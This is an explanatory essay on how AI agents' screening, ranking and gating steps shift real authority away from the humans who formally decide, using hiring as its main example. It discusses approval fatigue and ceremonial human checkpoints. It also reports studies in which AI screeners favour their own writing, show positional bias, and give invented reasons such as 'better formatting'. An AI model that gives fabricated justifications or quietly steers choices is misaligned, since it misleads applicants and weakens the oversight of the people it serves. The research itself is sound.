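# How an AI agent's screening, ordering and gating steps shape decisions that humans make

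## Preliminary steps, final decisions and who really decides

A preliminary step is any action an AI agent takes, before a final decision, that changes what the person deciding sees or can choose. The final decision is the choice that formally settles the matter, such as a job offer or an approved purchase. Organisations often have a person make the final decision but give AI agents much of the work before it, because they believe that whoever makes the final decision is in control. This is sometimes true, depending on what happened in the preliminary steps.

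Suppose a company advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications, 20 of them from people well suited to the work, though nobody knows in advance which 20. An AI agent reads all the applications, cuts them to a shortlist of 50, ranks the 50 and shows a manager the top 10. She reads those 10, interviews the people she likes and hires one.

Of the 999 applicants who didn't get the job, the shortlist excluded 950, the ranking excluded another 40 and the manager rejected nine. Formally, the decision was hers, since the company's rules name her and she signed the offer, but she never saw 99% of the applicants.

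### What happens between the instruction and the result

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and completes it through a sequence of actions, with a language model choosing which actions to take, in what order and how many as it goes. *Regulating AI Agents*, by the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), adds that such systems carry out long sequences of actions with limited or intermittent human oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface, a record of its state and a set of permissions. The authority people delegate to an agent can range from making recommendations to changing things directly. The hiring agent is near the recommending end. It sends no offers, so its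 work looks like clerical support on an organisation chart.

When a manager tells an agent to "find me ten good candidates", the agent has to decide what counts as relevant experience, whether a two-year gap matters, how to treat a degree from an unfamiliar university and how to break ties. The manager probably didn't think of most of these questions. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing agents take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands on a task. Later steps use the output of earlier ones, so an early interpretation of "relevant experience" can affect everything after it. The same agent may also take different steps if it repeats the task.

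The tasks given to AI agents are getting longer. On benchmarks, leading models can now complete software tasks that would take a person hours, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). For the same study, the company analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

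That division of labour may suit programming better than hiring. A failing test can reveal an agent's bad execution choice in code, but hiring has no equivalent test to show that a good applicant was put in the wrong pile. Choosing how to weigh a career gap also helps determine which applicants are considered at all, even though it sounds like a matter of execution.

Requiring a person to approve each step may not ensure careful review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) are consistent with this argument. Users approved 97% of requests to permit a single action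 but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The rejections of plans are more informative, because they show that people do push back when they can see a whole course of action. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check, rather than step-by-step human approval, the default on several of its subscription plans.

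### Screening, ordering and gating

The preliminary steps that matter most here are screening, ordering and gating. Screening removes options, as when the agent cuts 1,000 applications to 50. Ordering sets the sequence in which people see and compare the options or later steps process them, as when the agent ranks the 50.

Gating determines whether a case moves forward, waits or goes to a person, and when. It is the easiest of the three steps to overlook because the short version of the hiring story leaves it out. The agent might hold an application until a missing certificate arrives, pass unusual cases to a recruiter, or forward some files on Monday and the rest on Thursday. If the manager makes her offer on Wednesday, the applicants in Thursday's batch miss out on the job even though no one rejected them.

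A single action can involve both ordering and screening. Showing the manager only the top 10 files depends on their order, but it also screens out the other 40 people if she can't open their files. If she can scroll down to them, they still have a chance that depends on her habits.

Real recruitment tools combine the same steps. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed one for a municipality before it went into use. The tool rejects applicants who don't meet mandatory requirements, interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. It also contains a gate that recruiters cannot see. Human evaluators score a minority of the candidates, and the output doesn't show which ones.

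The assessment compared three ways of fitting the tool into the municipality's existing process. In the lightest version, the tool handles intake and checks hard requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In a deeper version, the recruiters and the hiring manager still hold a selection meeting, but they start from the tool's ranking instead of their own scores. In the deepest version, a cut-off on the ranking replaces the meeting. It sends the top group on to tests and interviews and excludes everyone else without a person assessing them. The assessment analysed process designs and has no data on who would have got the jobs. The software is identical in all three versions and the hiring manager always makes the final selection, but the candidates she can choose from differ.

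### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this arrangement among people long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders formally stand above a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

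Their model has a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one project or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one is bad enough that neither would choose without knowing more. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort. The superior gets *B* from her favourite project and, on average, α*B* from the subordinate's favourite, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well their interests match.

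If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because α*B* is better than the zero she gets from doing nothing. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α · *B*.

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) · *e*. Suppose, for illustration, that she becomes informed 10% of the time and he does 90% of the time. She then decides 10% of cases on her own judgement and he effectively decides 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. With α at 0.8, her expected payoff is about 0.75*B*, compared with 0.1*B* if she refused to approve anything she hadn't investigated. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible in this model, and urging her to be more diligent would not change that.

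The model also implies that a better subordinate gets less scrutiny. The superior gains (1 − α*e*)*B* from being informed. With α still at 0.8, that gain falls from 0.6*B* to 0.28*B* as *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so she has less reason to look. Overload and urgency also reduce scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of thesis juries, who usually have to approve if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. A manager who gets involved in hiring only when she receives a list of ten names is in much the same position.

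This theory is about people, and it applies to AI agents only by inference. The part about effort probably doesn't apply. In the model, a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects, so a superior can benefit from being too busy to interfere. An AI agent has no career to advance, and there is no obvious reason why it would read applications less carefully because a manager overruled it last week. The part about information applies more easily, since the agent has processed 1,000 files and the manager has read ten. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws this inference for AI decision support, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the right to sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns of a similar problem in research, where a human checkpoint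 can become ceremonial and leave a person responsible for outcomes they can't meaningfully control.

In one respect, the hiring manager is worse off than the superior in the model. Once informed, the superior can choose any project, but however well the manager knows her ten files, she can't hire any of the other 990 applicants unless she goes back to the full pool.

The authority she loses may pass to the people and companies behind the agent rather than to the agent itself. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) places it with whoever designs and configures the agent. Park places it further up, with the vendor of the underlying model. Using 20 business scenarios with two options each, Park compared an open model before and after the training that instils the vendor's chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate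 reasons to. A company can rewrite its prompts, but it cannot undo that training in a commercial model. The vendor may therefore hold some of the real authority over the company's hiring without knowing about the vacancy.

### The influence of a step

Real authority describes who is in control, but not how much a particular step mattered. A step's influence is the chance that the outcome would have differed if whoever performed the step had done it in another reasonable way, or P(*Y*(*s*′) ≠ *Y*(*s*)), where *s* is the way the step was done, *s*′ is a reasonable alternative and *Y* is the outcome with everything else held fixed.

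Suppose the agent built the shortlist by giving most weight to years of experience, and that an equally defensible rule would have given most weight to a short written exercise. The second rule would have replaced four of the ten people the manager saw. Fourteen people then appear on at least one of the two lists, and six appear on both. If the manager hires her favourite from whichever list she gets, she hires the same person either way only if her favourite among all fourteen is one of those six. If each of the fourteen is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance of a different hire is 8 in 14, or about 57%. If the second rule had replaced only one person, the chance would be 2 in 11, or about 18%.

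Measuring influence in a working system is harder than defining it. The equal-chances assumption is crude. If the manager's favourites tend to be outstanding candidates whom both rules would keep, the shortlist's influence could be close to zero. The figure also depends on which alternatives count as reasonable, and a wider set will often raise it.

The number of people a step removes is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose the job legally requires a licence and 900 applicants don't have one. Any reasonable screen would remove them, so removing them has no influence on who gets the job, while a small change near the top of the ranking might have a lot. The influences of different steps also don't add up to 100%. By the same crude assumption, a second manager with unrelated tastes would choose a different person from the shortlist of ten 90% of the time. The manager's choice and the agent's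 shortlist can both matter a great deal, so we can't rule out the influence of one by showing the influence of the other.

Under this definition, an agent can have influence without wanting it. For example, a spreadsheet that sorts applicants alphabetically has influence if the manager gets tired halfway down the list. *The Authority Resolution Framework* states that agents have no independent interest in gaining authority, but they can have influence whether or not that is true of every agent.

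Influence does not imply harm either. A manager who drew one name at random from the 1,000 would have a 2% chance of hiring a well-suited person. If eight of the agent's ten are well suited, a random draw from those ten would raise her chance to 80%. The agent also saves her about 50 hours of reading, at three minutes per application. Such an agent has enormous influence over the result, and the company benefits from it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a subordinate with real authority does the superior little harm when α is close to 1, but the manager may have no easy way of knowing what α is.

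Safeguards often concentrate on the end of the process. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks call for people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions, and the law often treats a decision differently from its preparation. Final-decision oversight means rules or reviews that apply only to the final decision. In the hiring case, it would examine the manager's reasons and whether she treated the ten candidates fairly, but it may miss the influence of the steps that produced those ten. If so, the alternative is step-level oversight, meaning rules or reviews that apply to the preliminary steps. It is unclear how this would work in practice, because a person who rechecked every small choice would be back to reading 1,000 applications.

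## Screening: options removed early cannot be chosen later

In the hiring example, the agent screens 1,000 applications and keeps 50. It turns the job description into criteria, scores each application against them from 1 to 10, and applies a cut-off. The cut-off can be a fixed score, such as 7 or above, or a fixed number of places, such as the top 50. With a fixed number of places, an applicant's chances also depend on who else applied, and every unsuitable person on the list takes a place from someone else.

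A ten-point scale also produces many ties among 1,000 applicants. If 30 score 8 or more and another 90 score 7, something other than the score, perhaps the order in which the files arrived, has to determine which 20 of those 90 get the remaining places.

Suppose 16 of the 20 well-suited applicants make the shortlist. The other 34 people on it are less suitable, and the manager can find that out by reading their files, which takes about 100 minutes at three minutes each. But she can find the four missing well-suited applicants only by going back to the 950 rejected applications. Even if she judges all 50 shortlisted files perfectly, she has only 16 well-suited people to choose from.

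*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes the same asymmetry: rejecting qualified candidates by mistake is irreversible, while keeping unqualified ones uses up scarce interview time. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) adds that an interview will probably expose a weak candidate who got through, but a strong candidate who was dropped has no recourse and may never learn why.

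When screening wrongly removes good applicants and nobody can correct the error, the harm to the employer depends on how many people it needs. A company with one vacancy may lose nothing when screening removes four of 20 good applicants, because it needs only one of the remaining 16, but a hospital that wants to hire every qualified nurse it can find loses four nurses. The four applicants lose their chance in either case, and complaints about automated rejection led to a US lawsuit against Workday, a maker of recruitment software. The employer is also unlikely to notice its mistake, because it sees how well people perform only if it hires them (the problem of selective labels).

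### The accuracy of the score and the length of the list

The chance that the best applicant passes the screening depends on how closely the agent's score tracks real suitability and on how many people the agent keeps. The table below gives approximate chances for a pool of 1,000 applicants, assuming that suitability and the errors in the score both follow bell curves. The correlation between score and suitability is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the score is perfect.

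| Correlation between score and suitability | Keep 10 | Keep 50 | Keep 100 | Keep 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 49% | 65% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A longer list can partly make up for an inaccurate score. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 50 files to 100 raises the best applicant's chance of surviving the screen by 16 percentage points and adds two and a half hours to the manager's reading. At 0.9, the same extra reading raises that chance by almost nothing.

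On these assumptions, a screen needs a correlation of nearly 0.9 to get 16 of the 20 best people into a list of 50, so the agent in the example is doing quite well. The four people it drops will mostly be the weaker ones among the 20, provided that errors are equally likely for everyone. If the score is least accurate for people with unusual careers, the best applicant could easily be one of the four.

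The accuracy an employer needs also depends on its goal. In *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, Lau and Ho (1997) studied how to pick good designs, such as factory layouts, from 1,000 candidates when each evaluation is noisy. The design that looks best is often very unlikely to be the true best. But the chance that the 50 best-looking designs include at least one of the true top 50 can be close to 100%, even with a lot of noise. Picking 50 designs at random would include at least one about 93% of the time. A crude screen can therefore be good enough for an employer who just wants someone good, even if it is unfair to many individual applicants.

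Longer lists bring diminishing returns in practice too. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) tested a research agent whose search results passed through a re-ranker, a model that improves the order of a list of candidates. When the re-ranker received 20 candidates instead of 10, the agent's accuracy rose by 6.8%. Going from 20 to 50 added another 2.2%.

### When a shortlist helps the person choosing

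Screening can remove good options, which the manager accepts because she can't read everything. But a shortlist can also help someone who has time to consider every option, by removing options they would have chosen by mistake.

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models this kind of screening mathematically. An algorithm ranks *n* items, one of which is the best, and shows its top *k* to a person, who must choose from those and picks the one she ranks highest. The algorithm effectively makes the choice alone when *k* is 1, and the person does when *k* equals *n*.

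Both rankings contain errors, which the Mallows model describes. The model starts from the true order and counts how many pairs of items a ranking puts the wrong way round. A ranking with *d* such pairs has probability

exp(−φ · *d*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes rankings with many errors rarer.

With three applicants and φ set to 1 for both the algorithm and the manager, either would pick the best applicant about 67% of the time alone. If the algorithm shows the manager its top two and she chooses between them independently, they pick the best applicant about 69% of the time. The algorithm leaves out the best applicant in 9% of cases, so the manager cannot choose that applicant, but the gains in the other cases are slightly larger than this loss.

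Donahue and colleagues proved that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, showing the person two items always gives a better chance of picking the best one than either would have alone, whatever the total number of items. The proof pairs each "good event", where the person picks the best item although the algorithm had not ranked it first, with a "bad event", where the person passes over the best item although the algorithm had ranked it first. Swapping the best item with the algorithm's top choice in both rankings turns a good event into its paired bad event. When two items are shown (*k* = 2), the swap removes exactly one error from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. A bad event is therefore never more likely than its paired good event, and some are less likely.

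When the two differ in accuracy, combining them does not always help. For three items and a list of two, a person with φ of 1.3 still benefits from an algorithm with φ of 1. But if the algorithm has φ of 1.3 and the person has φ of 1, the algorithm would do better alone. The person's accuracy matters more because a good algorithm already includes the best item nearly every time, so improving it further changes little, while the person's mistakes directly affect the final choice. An employer might still want a person to choose, for accountability, but in this model that would lose some accuracy.

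All of this assumes that she forms her own view. Donahue and colleagues also modelled anchoring, where seeing the algorithm's order influences her ranking. At the extreme, she treats that order as the truth and deviates from it only by mistake. The pair then does worse than the algorithm alone for any list of two or more that leaves something out. With three applicants and φ of 1, success falls from 69% to about 55%, because she adds random errors and no information. In simulations with five items and weaker anchoring, working together still helped if the anchoring was slight or the list was short.

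These results concern idealised rankings, and nobody in the study made a real decision. Still, they suggest that a manager needs a source of information besides the agent's scores, such as an interview. A shortlist with a rank beside each name makes independent judgement harder.

### Two-stage recommender and search systems

Recommender systems have used a similar two-stage process for years, because an accurate model is too slow to score millions of products for every visitor. A fast model, often called a retriever, picks a few candidates, and a slower, more accurate ranker puts them in order. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the retriever should favour recall, meaning it should catch as many relevant items as possible even if it also picks irrelevant ones, which the ranker can place lower.

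Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, split the loss in such a system into two parts:

(best item overall − item chosen) = (best item overall − best item on the list) + (best item on the list − item chosen).

In their tests on Amazon product data, the candidates came from several low-compute models, each searching its own part of the catalogue. With only a few models, most of the loss came from good items missing from the list. As more models were added, the list grew longer and the ranker's mistakes caused most of the loss. The same equation describes the hiring manager. She can reduce the last term by judging her files better, but she cannot control the gap between the best applicant and the best one on her list.

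Screening can remove most of the items that people would have chosen. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, Wang (2026) examined eight collections of products, films and news, and found that lists of 100 candidates contained only 2% to 19% of the items users went on to choose. On three Amazon collections, Wang tried language models of very different sizes as re-rankers, up to 671 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than the lightweight retriever's original order. Some earlier evaluations hid the problem by inserting the right answer into the list before testing the re-ranker. On the Amazon collections, scores fell by 92% to 95% under realistic conditions, without the inserted answer.

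Missing items don't explain all of Wang's result. On the one Amazon collection with enough data to check, the re-rankers achieved less than 16% of what was possible even with the items they had. Predicting someone's next purchase is also much harder than recognising a qualified accountant, and Wang doesn't claim that the findings hold for commercial systems with better retrieval and richer data. But Wang's point that the limit comes from the candidates the re-ranker sees, which may be fewer than the retriever found, transfers easily to hiring. If the manager opens ten files from a shortlist of 50, the "Keep 10" column of the table above applies.

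Other search tasks show more clearly what happens when a capable judge gets a poor list. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) built searches for properties that documents don't state openly, such as maths problems that need the same kind of reasoning but cover different topics. Language models could reliably recognise the right documents when they saw them, but even sophisticated search systems failed to find most of them. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever specially for such searches. On the maths task, its top 10 results contained 9% of the relevant problems, its top 50 contained 26% and its top 100 contained 41%. Suitability for a job is often hidden in a similar way, because an applicant may have done exactly the right work but described it in words that don't resemble the job advertisement.

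Screening can matter more when the final judge is better. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested searches for papers that could inspire new research. When the missing papers were put back on the list, the stronger re-rankers improved more than the weaker ones. Similarly, a skilled manager loses more from a shortlist that omits the best applicant than a manager who would have overlooked that applicant anyway.

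These studies do not show that shortlists should be abolished. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) examined how an AI system can choose the right capability from a large registry. When a language model had to consider every entry at once, its accuracy fell from 85% to 12% as the registry grew to thousands of entries. With a shortlist of 15, the right entry reached the list for about 56% of requests, and the re-ranker put it first in about 70% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 39%. A perfect re-ranker could have raised that rate to at most about 56%, because it could not choose entries missing from the shortlist.

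### Measured errors of AI screeners

An AI screener's mistakes are hard to measure because people rarely agree on which applicant was better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, got around this by constructing pairs of résumés in which one was better by design. For each pair, they generated a résumé that met a real job's requirements, then made a second version by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. They asked nine language models to choose the better résumé or abstain.

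When two résumés differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had generated the résumés. With three differences, it chose correctly in 98% to 99%. On the single-difference pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better, at 87% to 93%, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% to 67%. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released after these 2025 systems may make fewer mistakes.

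The models' errors were mostly abstentions. GPT-5 picked the worse résumé in only about 10% of the cases it got wrong and declined to choose in the rest. Abstaining is much less harmful if it sends both résumés to a person, but a screen with exactly 50 places may not allow that, and many real systems have to give an answer. The models also sometimes chose between equally qualified people for invented reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When many candidates are close to the cut-off, such reasons could determine who gets the last places.

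The test is easier than real screening because the better résumé had everything the other one had and something more, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the rate of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average.

A screener can also be inconsistent about the same person. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 fictional candidates and then changed only the presentation, such as by turning bullet points into paragraphs or polishing the prose. Small open models changed their verdict on which of two candidates was better, or whether they were equal, in about 29% to 46% of comparisons. These figures aren't error rates, because some of the changes corrected an earlier mistake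 and some involved candidates who were equally good. Still, the choice of résumé template can affect the result. Chen and Xiao did not test the large commercial models.

Pagan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as screeners on cover letters written by 11 models. For each job, they had the screener score 50 candidates on their CVs alone and treated the top 25 as the strong half. Then they added the letters and checked who stayed in the top 25. Even when the same model wrote every letter, about two of the 25 strong candidates (8%) dropped out because of what the researchers describe as scoring noise. When the strong candidates had letters from the worst-matched model and the others had letters from a model the screener favoured, another 1.8 dropped out on average.

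In that pairing, nearly four of 25 strong candidates lost their places on the shortlist, although the only change was a machine-written letter. Candidates counted as strong if the screener judged them so from their CVs, and none had applied for the jobs. The experiment therefore measures how easily the shortlist changes and can't show how many good employees a company would lose.

Scoring each application several times and averaging the scores reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) reported an early example of such a preference in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They gave GPT-4 a CV and an enhanced version of it with an extra award, scholarship, panel appearance and membership, all related to disability. GPT-4 showed a bias against the enhanced version, even though it contained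 more achievements. The study used one person's CV and one job, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

Xu and colleagues also found that screening models consistently prefer their own writing. They simulated shortlists of four from pools of ten résumés. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the screening model. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation.

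Simply telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé reduced its measured bias from 82% to 61%. Combining its vote with those of two small Llama models, which had little preference for their own writing, reduced the bias to 30%. But the small models may be bad at assessing candidates. When Chen and Xiao tested one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, it scored the stronger candidate higher in only 55% of pairs. An employer who adopts the voting scheme could remove much of the bias and still reject more good applicants than before.

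## Ordering: how sequence changes which option wins

After the agent shortlists 50 applicants, it ranks them and shows the manager the top 10. The order of those 10 files can affect whom she hires, even though she is free to open all of them.

An option's position in a list affects how much attention it gets. When someone compares options a few at a time, the order of the comparisons can also affect which option is left at the end.

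### Position in a list

Researchers who study web search often describe position effects with the examination model. It assumes that people choose an option only after looking at it, that the chance of looking depends only on the position, and that the chance of choosing after looking depends only on the option. The chance that someone chooses an option in position *i* is then

*e*ᵢ · *a*,

where *e*ᵢ is the chance that they look at position *i* and *a* is the option's appeal, meaning the chance that they choose it once they have looked.

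Suppose the manager is busy this week and has a 90% chance of reading the first file and a 60% chance of reading the second. If she reads the stronger applicant's file, there is a 50% chance that she offers an interview. For the weaker applicant, the chance is 40%. If the agent puts the weaker applicant first, that person gets an interview 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4) and the stronger one only 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). In the opposite order, the figures are 45% for the stronger applicant and 24% for the weaker. The applicant listed second is more likely to get an interview than the one listed first only if their file, once read, is more than 1.5 times as likely to lead to an offer.

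The manager doesn't misjudge anyone in this example. Her opinion of each file is the same in both orders, so someone reviewing her reasons would find nothing wrong.

The chance that the file in place *i* is read, *e*ᵢ, is hard to measure from ordinary records because applicants near the top of a list are usually both more visible and better qualified. If the same file is randomly placed first or second, its appeal cancels out when one interview rate is divided by the other. The stronger applicant gets an interview 45% of the time from first place and 30% from second, so a file in first place is 1.5 times as likely to be read as one in second.

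The model leaves out what people infer from a rank. A manager may take first place as a sign of quality, which is the anchoring that Donahue and colleagues modelled. A file's appeal to her then also depends on its position. Relying on rank can be sensible if she has time for only three files and the agent ranks well, because reading the top three saves her effort. If the agent ranks badly, the same reliance misleads her.

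### The order of comparisons

An agent may also compare applicants in pairs, since it is often easier to say which of two people is better than to give each a fair score out of ten. It keeps the winner, compares that person with the next applicant and continues to the end of the list.

Suppose three applicants remain, and the agent compares them in pairs, putting through whoever is better on at least two of three criteria. The applicants rank A-B-C on experience, B-C-A on a written exercise, and C-A-B on references. A beats B on experience and references, B beats C on experience and the exercise, and C beats A on the exercise and references. Each applicant therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, a pattern called a majority cycle.

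| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Whoever enters last wins. Each row looks fair if you read it alone, because the final winner really did beat the person she faced.

Cycles are not very common with so few options. If the three criteria ranked three applicants independently and at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. Cycles become more likely with more applicants and less likely when the criteria tend to agree. An applicant who beats each of the others in a direct comparison wins whatever the order.

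That guarantee fails if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the best of ten applicants has a 90% chance of winning any comparison. She has a 90% chance of being chosen if she enters last, when she has to win only once, but about a 39% chance if she is in the opening pair and has to win nine times in a row. An agent that works down a list this way favours late entrants even when there is no cycle.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any starting option to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point. His proof covers options that vary along two or more dimensions, such as the level of a tax and the level of spending, and voters who each prefer options closer to their own ideal. The result holds when no option beats all the others, which is usually the case. Someone who knows the voters' preferences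 and controls the agenda can therefore get any result.

McKelvey's theorem applies only partly to hiring. Its agenda-setter can introduce any option at any time, and so controls which options are considered as well as their order. An agent can't invent applicants to fill gaps in the sequence. But the theorem also assumes that voters always choose the option they prefer in the current pair. That may fit an agent's fixed scoring rules better than it fits a parliament, whose members can vote tactically if they see where the agenda is heading.

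Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied agenda control in a real vote. They belonged to a large flying club that was meeting to vote on its fleet of aircraft, and they designed the agenda to favour their own preferences. The club chose the kind of fleet they wanted. They then tested their theory in laboratory experiments with voting groups and concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental.

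In Plott and Levine's theory, people vote between sets of options rather than single options. A voter facing two sets may pick the one that contains her favourite, avoid the one that contains her least favourite, or pick the one whose options she likes better on average. Plott and Levine assumed that each voter had some probability of using each rule, which let them predict how a group would respond to different groupings. When options are grouped this way, one that would beat every other in a direct comparison can still lose early because it shares a set with unpopular ones.

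An AI agent could do the same thing to a manager without intending to. It might first ask whether she wants an internal or an external candidate, then whether she wants someone senior or junior. If the best applicant is external but most of the other external applicants are weak, the manager may answer "internal" and never compare the best applicant with anyone. This is an inference from committees to a single person. Plott and Levine wrote that the limits of an agenda's power were not yet known.

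### Search rankings and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on ranking and human choice in 2015. They ran five experiments with 4,556 people in two countries, according to their later summary, *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016). Participants read short introductions to political candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine and gave their choice again. Everyone in an experiment could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top.

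In the first experiment, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. Each group had 34 people and 30 documents. In the group whose results favoured candidate A, votes for A rose from 8 to 22. In the group whose results favoured candidate B, votes for B rose only from 23 to 24. In a control group, which saw a balanced order, votes for A fell from 17 to 14.

Epstein and Robertson (2016), in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, restated their main claims that a biased order of search results can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig accepts that there is an effect but argues that the measure behind these figures strongly exaggerates it.

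The measure divides the total votes that the favoured candidates gained by the votes they already had. In the first experiment, they started with 31 votes and gained 15, which gives 48%. But the two groups had 68 people, so the net gain was only 22% of the voters. The choice of denominator matters even more with three candidates, because each starts with a smaller share.

The most realistic experiment took place in India just before a real election, with 2,150 participants who knew the three candidates. The favoured candidates gained 77 votes in total, or between 2% and 4% of the voters in each group. On the original measure, this is 10.6%. Zweig explains that the 20% figure comes from leaving out people who switched away from the favoured candidate, and that the 80% figure comes from one of many subgroups, where a large result could easily appear by chance.

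Her criticism seems right. An effect of 2% to 4% could still decide a close election, and the larger shifts among people who knew nothing about the candidates are relevant to hiring, since a manager usually knows nothing about the applicants before opening the list. The parallel with hiring is inexact, though, because the voters were learning about candidates from ranked documents, while the manager is choosing among the ranked items themselves.

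Later experiments also found the effect. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reported three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, with a shift of 39.0% in the replication. Zweig's objection to the original percentages applies to this figure too. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reported another close replication. Since Epstein is an author of both papers, replications by unconnected teams would be more convincing.

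### AI agents as choosers

Agents also choose from lists themselves. Before a person sees anything, an agent may have picked a search result, a supplier or a piece of software, and whatever affected its choice also affects what the person gets.

The examination model fits some of these cases badly. When a language model receives a whole list in its prompt, no file is left unopened, but position can still change how much weight each option gets, and the favoured position need not be the first.

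*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested the effect of ordering in a mock online shop. The researchers asked agents to buy a product from a page of listings and randomised the positions to isolate their effect. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between about 3,700 and 4,000 choices. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead gave half that increase.

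The researchers also calculated how much a seller could raise its price without losing sales after moving from the second row to the first. The price could roughly double with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but rise by only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effects.

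Options can also be ordered by when they arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses such as restaurants and contractors. The shopping agents searched for businesses, messaged them, received proposals and paid. Every model tested was severely biased towards the first proposal, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

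A gap of that size can arise even if the agent has no preference for early offers. If 60% of offers are acceptable and an agent takes the first acceptable one it receives, the first business to reply wins 60% of the time and the fourth about 4%, even if the two are equally good. Stopping early makes sense when waiting for more offers takes a lot of time or money, but an AI agent can usually read three more proposals with little of either.

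The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 still find order effects, but their size and even direction vary a lot. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers choosing between two products picked the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the listings contained little other information to base a choice on. When the products differed only in position and price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models that took price into account. For the small models Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which largely ignored price, it was worth more than 80%.

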